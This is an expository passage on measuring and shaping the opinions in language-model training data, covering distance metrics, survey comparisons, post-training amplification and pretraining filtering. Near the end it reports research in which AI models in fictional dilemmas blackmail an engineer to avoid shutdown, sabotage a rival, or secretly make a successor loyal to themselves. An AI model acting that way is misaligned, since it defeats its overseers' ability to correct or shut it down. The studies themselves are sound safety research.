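The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It is 0.03 for 70% against 50% and 0.11 for 20% against 0%, although total variation is 0.2 in both cases, so the divergence puts more weight on opinions that one side lacks entirely. Durmus and colleagues subtract its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, from 1 to get a similarity score, which is 0.83 for 70% against 50%.

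Neither measure recognises that some answers are closer together than others. Suppose everyone in the public trusts scientists "a great deal", on a scale that continues with "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Total variation is 1 for a corpus in which every text expresses a fair amount of trust, and also 1 for a corpus in which every text expresses none. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers have to move. With $N$ ordered answers, and with $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the shares of the corpus and the public that gave one of the first $k$ answers, it is

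$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

The first corpus is 1 step from the public and the second is 3. Dividing by the maximum, $N-1$, gives 0.33 and 1.

All three measures work on one question at a time, and researchers average them over a survey. Pearson correlation instead looks across questions. If $c_j$ is the share of the corpus that supports policy $j$ and $s_j$ is the share of the public that does, then

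$$r = \frac{\sum_j (c_j-\bar c)(s_j-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j-\bar c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all the policies. It is 1 when the corpus and the public rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 when one rises as the other falls.

Because the formula subtracts the averages, correlation ignores any constant difference. Here is a corpus that is 20 points more supportive than the public on every question:

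| Policy | Public | Distance from public's average | Corpus | Distance from corpus's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | −15 | 55% | −15 |
| B | 45% | −5 | 65% | −5 |
| C | 70% | +20 | 90% | +20 |

The third and fifth columns are identical, so the correlation is 1, even though the public rejects policies A and B and most of the corpus supports them. The correlation can also be −1 when the levels of support are nearly the same. For example, if the public's support for three policies is 50%, 51% and 52%, and the corpus's is 52%, 51% and 50%, they never differ by more than two points.

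A high correlation therefore shows only that the corpus and the survey respondents rank the policies in roughly the same order. The same limit applies when models are compared with a survey. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models, all now outdated, against the WVS questions on justifiable acts and found a correlation of 0.90 for the best one. That model could still have been more permissive than people about every act. An auditor who reports a correlation should also report the average gap.

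An auditor also can't easily tell whether a distance is large without another distance to compare it with. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine early models with the American public and found that most were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. An auditor can likewise compare a corpus's distance from the public with the distance between two familiar groups.

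### Supreme Court cases in five corpora

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared corpora, models and survey respondents on the same questions. They used the 32 Supreme Court cases in SCOPE, each with two options. One case was about whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

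The corpora were Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. For each corpus and case, the researchers went through three steps:

1. **Retrieve documents.** They searched for keywords about the subject and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, on whether execution by lethal injection is constitutional, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees".
2. **Score each document.** The language model Llama 3 70B rated how far the document supported the Court's decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated.
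3. **Convert the scores.** They averaged the scores for the case and turned the average into a probability of supporting the decision.

The paper gives no formula for the last step. The obvious one is $(S-1)/4$, where $S$ is the average score, so that 1 becomes 0%, 3 becomes 50% and 5 becomes 100%. Any increasing linear formula would give the same correlations, but the choice would affect the other three measures.

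Only 1,360 of the billions of documents in Dolma matched the keywords for *Baze v. Rees*, so the search apparently required the names as well as the subject, and would have missed most everyday arguments about executions. The researchers also dropped documents of 4,000 words or more, because Llama could not process very long texts. This left 1,570 of 5,903 documents for a case about gun control, and between 57 and 2,005 per case overall.

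To validate Llama's scores, people rated a sample of the documents, and the Spearman correlation between their scores and Llama's was 0.68. The main text gives the sample as 80 documents, but an appendix describes 60, of which two people rated 20 and one person rated the rest. The correlation between the two people was 0.76, so Llama agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. However, Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a labeller that leaned towards high scores could do just as well, and this check can't show whether the average scores are too high or too low.

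The researchers also recalculated the averages many times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the documents, and the averages barely changed. This shows that no small set of documents determined the result, but it doesn't show whether other keywords would have found documents with different opinions.

Opinions in the corpora differed from the public's, sometimes by a lot. Of the survey's respondents, 78.8% agreed with the Court in *Baze v. Rees* that lethal injection is constitutional. The Dolma documents about the case had an average score of 2.25, or 31% with the straight-line conversion. The people who write about the case by name probably include many lawyers and campaigners, so the gap may be weak evidence about Dolma's other text on the death penalty.

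### The Williams test and the results by model

Xu and colleagues then asked eight models the survey questions, with six versions of each prompt and five answers per version. They calculated the share of answers supporting the Court in each of the 32 cases, and correlated these shares with each corpus and with four human references: the whole public, Democrats, Republicans and the justices.

If a model's correlation is 0.53 with a corpus and 0.48 with Democrats, the difference may be chance. An ordinary test for two correlations would be wrong here, because it assumes that they come from separate data, and these share the model's answers. The Williams test allows for the overlap. Write $r_{12}$ for the model's correlation with the corpus, $r_{13}$ for its correlation with the human group, and $r_{23}$ for the correlation between the corpus and the group. In its usual form, the test statistic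 for $n$ questions is

$$t = (r_{12}-r_{13})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{23})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{12}+r_{13})^2}{4}(1-r_{23})^3}}$$

$$K = 1-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}$$

With 32 cases, $t$ must exceed about 2.05 to be significant at the 5% level. If $r_{23}$ were 0.3, the difference between 0.53 and 0.48 would give a $t$ of only 0.28.

| Model | Corpus linked to the model | Result |
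|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Instruct | Dolma | 0.63 with Dolma, significantly higher than with the human groups |
| OLMo-SFT | Dolma | 0.57 with Dolma, significantly higher than with the human groups |
| Llama 3 70B | RedPajama (approximate) | 0.53 with RedPajama, not significantly higher than its 0.48 with Democrats |
| Llama 3 8B | RedPajama (approximate) | Significant correlations with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, but not with the human groups |
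| Gemma 7B | Unknown | Same as Llama 3 8B |
| GPT-4o | Unknown | Significantly higher with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the human groups |
| T0 | C4 (approximate) | Significant only with the whole public |
| BLOOMZ | OSCAR and the Pile (approximate) | No significant correlation with Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models reflect their training data more than they reflect public opinion. The evidence supports this for the two OLMo models, but 32 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for OLMo-Instruct's correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. T0's results show why correlations shouldn't be ranked by eye. Its only significant correlation was with the public, but the Williams test found that this correlation was significantly higher only than the one with the justices.

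The researchers also tested two post-training datasets and found no significant correlation with the OLMo models. They found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, so the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that post-training didn't matter.

### What an average of 3 can hide

Averaging the scores loses information that matters for the comparison. An average of 3 could come from documents that are all neutral, or from equal numbers of fierce supporters and opponents. The first corpus would teach a model nothing about either side's arguments. The table shows four sets of 100 documents, using the straight-line conversion:

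| Scores | Average | Converted to support | Support among documents that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 3 | 50% | None take a side |
| 50 score 1 and 50 score 5 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 score 1, 60 score 3 and 32 score 5 | 3.48 | 62% | 80% |
| All 4 | 4 | 75% | 100% |

In the third row, neutral documents move the converted score towards 50%, although supporters outnumber opponents by four to one. In the last row, every document mildly supports the decision and the converted score is 75%, but a survey with two options would count each mild supporter in full and give 100%. The converted score combines how many texts support a decision with how strongly they support it, while the survey measures only how many. The last column is therefore the better match for SCOPE, provided the auditor also reports how many documents were neutral.

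Surveys have a similar problem with "don't know" answers. *EvalMORAAL* rescales WVS answers to run from −1 to 1 and counts "don't know" as 0, so a person with no opinion looks the same as one in the middle. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes setting such answers to 0 before rescaling, when the scale still ran from 1 to 10. That would make someone without an opinion count as more disapproving than someone who says an act is never justifiable. Leaving these people out of the average and reporting their share separately avoids both errors.

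### Corpora the models never saw

Only the two OLMo models were trained on the corpus that Xu and colleagues paired them with. RedPajama imitates the first Llama's training data, not Llama 3's, and OpenAI and Google have not disclosed what GPT-4o and Gemma were trained on. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the public corpora as reasonable substitutes.

GPT-4o correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of their text it was trained on. These three corpora correlate highly with one another, like those that Ceron and colleagues studied, so a high correlation can't show which one a model learned from. It also can't rule out a source that all three share, such as the news sites that most crawls collect. The only direct evidence comes from one corpus and two versions of one model.

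### Weighting a corpus to match a population

If a corpus differs from the population because some groups wrote too little of it, an auditor can estimate what it would look like with the right proportions. Each document from group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

where $q_g$ is the group's share of the population and $p_g$ is its share of the documents. This is the overrepresentation ratio turned upside down.

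Suppose people over 50 are half of the population but wrote 10% of the documents. To match the population, their documents get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and everyone else's get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If 80% of the older writers' documents support a policy and 40% of the others do, weighting raises the share that support it from 44% to 60%, which turns a minority into a majority.

The estimate is now less certain, because it depends heavily on a few documents. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

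$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 1,000 documents, the weights add up to $100 \times 5 + 900 \times 0.556 = 1{,}000$, and their squares add up to $100 \times 25 + 900 \times 0.309 = 2{,}778$. The effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/2{,}778 = 360$, or 36% of the original, and the margin of error grows by two thirds, from about 3 percentage points to about 5.

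Pollsters make the same trade-off. Pew Research Center reports a margin of error of 1.6 points for its 5,166 respondents in August 2026, the same as a simple random sample of about 3,750 would have. It also trims the most extreme weights, because a little bias can be worth accepting for a more stable estimate.

An auditor can often avoid the loss by sampling more of the small group, as Pew does with Asian Americans, because the corpus has more of that group's documents than the sample included. An auditor who can tell which documents older people wrote could take 500 from each age group, and every weight would then be 1. Weighting also requires knowing who wrote each document, which is a harder problem because most web pages don't show the writer's age.

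Weighting the sample also changes only the auditor's estimate. To change what the model learns from, a developer would have to weight each of the older writers' documents about nine times as heavily as anyone else's in training (5 / 0.56 ≈ 9).

### Why weighting can't supply absent views

If a group wrote nothing in the corpus, $p_g$ is 0 and its weight is undefined. Reweighting can't add arguments that no document contains.

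More often, a group is present in the corpus but some of its members are missing, which is harder to notice. Suppose half of the people over 50 live in cities, where 80% support the policy, and half live in the countryside, where 30% do. Support among all people over 50 is then 55%. If only the city dwellers write online, support among people over 50 in the corpus is 80%. Giving their documents a larger weight doesn't correct that figure and increases its influence on the total.

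Weighting works when the people who wrote resemble the people in their group who didn't. Pew relies on a similar assumption about the 97% who never answer, but it can check some of its results against official figures such as election returns. An auditor can check most opinions in a corpus only against the survey itself. If a view appears in the survey but not in the corpus, the developer has to collect new text, because repeating the existing documents would give the model the same arguments again. The developer could, for example, digitise local newspapers or pay people to write or to record interviews.

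## How the composition of training data changes a model's values

Studies by Ceron and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues found that language models' stances correlate with those in web corpora, but the corpora are too similar for the correlation to show which text a model learned from. The stances in the corpus and the model may also have a common source, because the people who write most of the web's English, mainly in wealthy Western countries, also supply much of the post-training data.

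A model may get some of its opinions from RLHF rather than from its pretraining corpus. RLHF often uses a reward model, a separate program that scores answers roughly as annotators would. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions from OpinionQA. Some matched the public's opinions more closely than others, but the ranking of groups by how well they matched was similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. A developer who used one of these reward models might push a model towards those people's opinions, whatever the pretraining text contained.

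Controlled experiments avoid much of this problem by training models that differ only in their data.

### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran such an experiment on post-training. They took questions from OpinionQA and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

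With help from language models, Liu and colleagues reworded each question in 25 ways. They then used half of each set for training, which gave the party corpus 2,500 examples. They made eleven versions of this corpus with the same questions, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They did the same for education and religion.

They then trained three pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) using SFT, DPO and GRPO. Each method uses the mixture in its own way. With 60% Democratic answers:

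- SFT trains the model to reproduce the Democratic answer in 60% of the examples and the Republican answer in the rest.
- DPO always presents both answers, and marks the Democratic one as better in 60% of the pairs.
- GRPO has the model write eight answers to a question. It rewards those that match the Democratic answer 60% of the time, and those that match the Republican answer 40% of the time.

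Training always started with SFT, because it teaches a pretrained model to reply with an option number. The five training paths were SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Only the last stage used the mixture under test. Any earlier stages used a balanced corpus, so the models usually had no strong preference when the last stage began.

### Agreement and amplification

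Let $p$ be the share of the corpus that gives group 1's answers. After training, $n_1(p)$ of the model's answers match group 1's most common answer and $n_2(p)$ match group 2's. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

Answers that match neither group don't count. A model amplifies the imbalance in its corpus if its agreement score is further from 0.5 than $p$ is, on the same side:

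$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5 \\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5 \end{cases}$$

For example, after SFT on a corpus with 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, which means it gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the rest. The amplification is the difference between the score and the Democratic share of the corpus, 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, the score was 0.26 and the amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

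Liu and colleagues tested each model on "covered" questions, whose rewordings were in the training data, and on "uncovered" questions from the other half of the set. The table shows the amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. The largest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
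|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

The models amplified the imbalance on covered questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed in five times as many exam questions as opinions, and when they started from already post-trained models.

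The negative figures for uncovered questions mean the models leaned the same way as their corpus, but less strongly, so opinions on some subjects spread to others. Most of this shift happened as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, and more lopsided mixtures had little further effect.

A model trained on a corpus that matches a 60/40 split in public opinion therefore will not necessarily reproduce that split. In this experiment, the model would usually overstate the majority's share on subjects that the corpus covered and often understate it on others. An auditor who finds that the opinions in a post-training dataset match a survey still has to test the model.

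Amplification was weaker when Liu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasons before choosing an option. The training examples used reasons that GPT-5.4 had written for each group's answer. On covered questions, these models' agreement scores stayed close to the mixture, so a 60/40 corpus produced scores near 60/40. On uncovered questions, they shifted even less than the models that answered directly. They still learned a preference, since more Democratic examples produced more Democratic answers.

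In one of the paper's checks, the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order. The effect of the corpus usually reversed too, so that more Democratic examples led to fewer Democratic answers. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers rather than the opinions next to them. Other models are also sensitive to option order, but this result is a good reason not to assume that amplification would be equally large in ordinary conversation.

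### Why training enlarges a majority

Part of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer. If a model learned to give the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, the recorded answer would be Democratic every time. A user who received randomly sampled answers would see the 60/40 split instead.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and each group's full distribution of answers. The amplification was smaller, especially after SFT, but it didn't disappear. This check is weaker than it looks because it compares the model with the groups rather than with the mixture. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree with a statement, and a model trained on a 60/40 mixture agrees with 60% probability. The model has reproduced the mixture exactly, but because 60% is above the Democrats'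 55%, the check gives it a score of 1, as if it were completely Democratic. On many of the party questions, the two parties' distributions are this close.

Methods that optimise a reward can also enlarge a majority in the probabilities themselves. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for RLHF, which also applies to DPO. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

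$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually set the difference between two rewards to the logarithm of the odds, here $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If the model began with equal probabilities, it ends up giving A a probability of 60% when $\beta$ is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. Liu and colleagues' DPO setting corresponds to 10, although three passes over a small corpus need not take a model all the way to the optimum.

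GRPO amplified less, perhaps because it learns only from differences among the model's own answers. If all eight answers to a question are the same, their rewards hardly differ and the model has almost nothing to learn from. DPO tends to make a model confident, so its answers vary less and a later GRPO stage may have little effect. The path that ends with DPO and then GRPO may therefore show low amplification because the last stage changed little, rather than because it copied the mixture faithfully.

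A one-sided dataset can also make it harder for users to get the other side's view. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism over collectivism, using questions with one answer for each end. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family life, which the training data had left out. As training continued, they increasingly failed to answer from the opposite side even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. They failed mainly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and further training on that skill alone restored much of the ability. A developer who wants a model to express many views therefore can't rely on the variety in the pretraining corpus if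 the post-training data represent only one view.

### Undoing a learned preference

An auditor who finds a lopsided model may recommend training it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this approach. They gave Llama preferences of different strengths, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained it again on each of the eleven mixtures.

In a second round of SFT, a corpus with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers was enough to bring a model to equal agreement with both parties, whatever its starting point. DPO preserved much more of the original preference. A balanced corpus left the models close to where they began, and neutralising a strongly Republican model took a clear majority of Democratic answers. GRPO after SFT had a similar effect, except in the most extreme case.

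Training paths with both DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. When GRPO came last, no mixture could restore equal agreement for 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models. When DPO came last, the same was true of 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen models and no OLMo models.

The training path that least amplified the imbalance in its corpus was also the worst at removing an earlier preference. SFT was the best at removing one, but it strongly amplified the imbalance when the new corpus was unbalanced. A balanced dataset therefore does not guarantee a balanced model, because the right mixture depends on the training method and on the preferences the model already has.

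### Olmo 3's values from stage to stage

Liu and colleagues' datasets are artificial, since each example is a survey question with a known answer. In 2026, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the values of a real model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose data and intermediate versions are public.

The test has 43,960 requests, each of which sets two values against each other without naming them. A language model compared Olmo's replies with sample answers that favoured or opposed each value, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking of 265 values. They did this after pretraining, after each of two rounds of SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

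Olmo's values became safer during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and less safe during direct preference optimization (DPO). Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and suitability for the user's age rose in the ranking and then fell, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom fell and then rose. The SFT data included examples written to teach safety, which probably explains the initial shift. The last stage of training changed the values little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check, as in mathematics.

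"Safer" partly means "more likely to refuse", because for some values the sample answers that favoured the value most were refusals. A model that refuses to reproduce a song, for example, scores well on intellectual property rights. In a version of the test without refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, so the changes were not only about refusing. But because these values move together, the rankings contain much less independent information than they would if all 265 values varied separately.

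### What reading the data can miss

The study then tried to predict changes in values from the data alone, which is what an auditor of post-training data would like to do. It compared three ways of turning text into numbers. Text embeddings come from a separate program and represent what a text means. Activations are the numbers inside the model itself as it processes the text, so they also reflect what the model has already learned. Gradients estimate how training on an example would change those activations. For embeddings and activations, the method had four steps:

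1. For each training example, calculate the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer or, in SFT, between the training answer and the one the model would have given anyway.
2. Represent each value by sample answers that express it.
3. Measure how far the differences point towards each value, and average over the dataset.
4. Rank the values by this average, and compare the ranking with how the model's values actually changed.

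Most of the predictions did better than chance, though a general tendency to refuse explains part of this success, and the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. Embeddings tended to work better for SFT, and activations for DPO. A dataset of buggy code was an important exception. Training on it lowered some safety-related values, although the requests were ordinary programming tasks. Embeddings failed to predict this, while activations gave a moderate correlation. The example shows that a model can learn something from a dataset that a reader would not find in it.

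An auditor who reads preference data can also wrongly predict whether it will make a model more or less safe. Training on the harmlessness part of the HH dataset made Olmo less safe, even though the preferred answers in it are safer than the rejected ones. This is probably because even the preferred answers were less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. To predict the effect of a preference dataset, an auditor therefore has to compare the dataset's answers with the model's own.

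Tracing a model's behaviour back to individual examples has a similar limit. After DPO, Olmo sometimes went along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The researchers found the training example that most encouraged this, in which the preferred answer complied with a request, and another that favoured refusal. Every behaviour has a most influential example, so finding one doesn't explain why it outweighed the examples that pushed the other way.

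Liu and colleagues found that opinions can spread through text that contains none. They trained Llama models to favour one group, had these teacher models answer 5,000 exam or arithmetic questions, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models shifted slightly towards the same group as their teachers. The gap between smaller models with opposite teachers averaged about 1 to 6 percentage points, compared with 63 points between the teachers themselves on covered questions. The effect is small, but no stance classifier would have flagged the arithmetic, and data that pass a screen for harmful content can still misalign a model.

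### Removing harmful text from pretraining data

Post-training datasets are small enough that researchers can train many versions of a model. Pretraining experiments cost far more, so researchers usually compare a handful of small models.

Longpre and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data makes a model produce less toxic text but also makes it worse at identifying toxicity. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of the pretraining data without eliminating them.

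A more recent result favours filtering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) examined whether models learn how an AI should behave from what people write about AI, including science fiction and research on deceptive systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them with 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

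On 2,671 questions drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model whose data was filtered to remove most discussion of AI. On 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. Guessing would give 50%, so the first model had only a weak preference for the good action, and filtering strengthened it. The filter was a crude one based on word lists, and it removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of text that wasn't negative about AI.

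Other experiments support keeping some harmful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. The more 4chan data a model was trained on, the more toxic its output was and the better it recognised toxicity. But when the researchers adjusted the models' activations during generation to reduce toxicity, models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than the one trained on none. Toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan data was too high.

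The proposed explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept is by

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction, of length 1, that represents concept $i$ inside the model. If $E_i$ is close to 1, some other concept lies along almost the same line, and suppressing one will disturb the other. In a miniature model with room for only four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the activations also detected toxicity more accurately after training on 4chan, though only by about one percentage point on average.

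*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a strict filter can make a model less safe. The researchers scored web text for risk from 0 to 5 and trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on all of the text and the other only on text that scored 0. Both models then went through the same safety training, followed by brief training on mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The model trained on all of the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

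These results don't directly contradict one another, because the experiments removed different text and tested different behaviour. Tice and colleagues removed text about one subject and then asked the model about it. Maini and colleagues removed everything with any sign of risk, which also deprives a model of a lot of ordinary knowledge, and tested whether it would help with harmful requests. The stage of training at which a model is tested also matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, filtering gave better results in the pretrained model, but including a moderate amount of 4chan data was better after steering.

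An auditor should be careful about applying any of these results to a real corpus. The smallest amount of 4chan that Li and colleagues added was 5% of the data, whereas GPT-4o labelled about 0.3% of FineWeb's pages as promoting hate or violence. None of the experiments tested a share that small, or whether halving it would make any difference.

### Keeping harmful text with context

Maini and colleagues also tried alternatives to deletion. They had a language model rewrite pages of moderate risk so that they explained the danger or the history. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, then rewrote these as educational articles about ethics. Finally, they scattered a special warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model could learn to associate the tag with harm and avoid continuations that were likely to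 lead to it. Each row adds to the one above, except that the second replaces the first:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% |

The timing of the tags mattered. When the researchers used them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of the requests succeeded. The context's effect also had to last through later training, and the pretraining changes helped most with this. Immediately after safety training, all the models refused nearly every request. They differed only after the later training on mathematics.

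The table can't show how much of the improvement came from the context itself, because the additions also introduced a lot of new text, some of it similar to the refusals that score well on the test.

Rewriting also changes whose values the corpus expresses. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a factual caption. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynching was often connected to racism "and a lack of understanding", and the published passage mentions neither the year nor the town. The explicit condemnation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that rewrote the page. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens this way. An auditor of such a corpus should treat the rewriting model as one of the main sources of its text.

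### Adding examples of good behaviour

Tice and colleagues got a much larger effect from adding text than from removing it. They had other models write about 15 million documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a choice like those in the test questions. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other badly. Each set made up about 1% of one model's training data:

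| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered to remove discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The article questions are an easy test, because the researchers generated an average of 2,815 good documents per question. The textbook questions are stronger evidence because they had no matching documents, though they still concern the same kinds of dilemma. Filtering the data as well as adding documents made little further difference. The error estimates cover changes in prompt wording but not differences between training runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

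The effect persisted after SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit, so a developer could try it without restarting pretraining. Average performance on tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

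More surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad behaviour can be easier to remove from a model trained on more examples of it. An auditor who compared only the two corpora, or only the two pretrained models, would have ranked the final models in the wrong order.

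### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The best training examples may be those that explain why an action is right. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it still misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

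Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant facing similar temptations and never giving in cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new answers in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data, even though the dilemmas and the correct actions were much the same.

Three million tokens from a dataset much less like the test worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. In this smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

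Training on the advice also produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas improved the test results without a comparable improvement in the audit. The researchers warn that such narrow training is risky because it can hide a problem that the test would otherwise have detected.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave admirably. This also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%, even though the texts didn't demonstrate how to act in the tests. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text. In support of this, they found that Claude behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

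These experiments suggest that auditors should label the reasons a text gives as well as the conclusion it reaches. The transcripts in both datasets show an assistant doing the right thing, but one dataset cut misbehaviour to 15% and the other cut it to 3%. An audit that recorded only the assistant's actions would have rated the two datasets the same.

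## Auditing a corpus that outsiders cannot open

Most of the audits described so far required access to the text. The developers of the most widely used models don't release their training data, so an outside auditor has to rely on a few indirect clues and on what these companies disclose, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

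The 18-point drop exaggerates the decline. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, several became stricter, and the list of companies changed. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used, but in 2025 it did not.

Five of the indicators cover the data's size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. Others cover the instructions companies give to people who write new training data, and where those people live. No indicator covers the opinions in the text, so a company could get full marks without revealing anything about those opinions.

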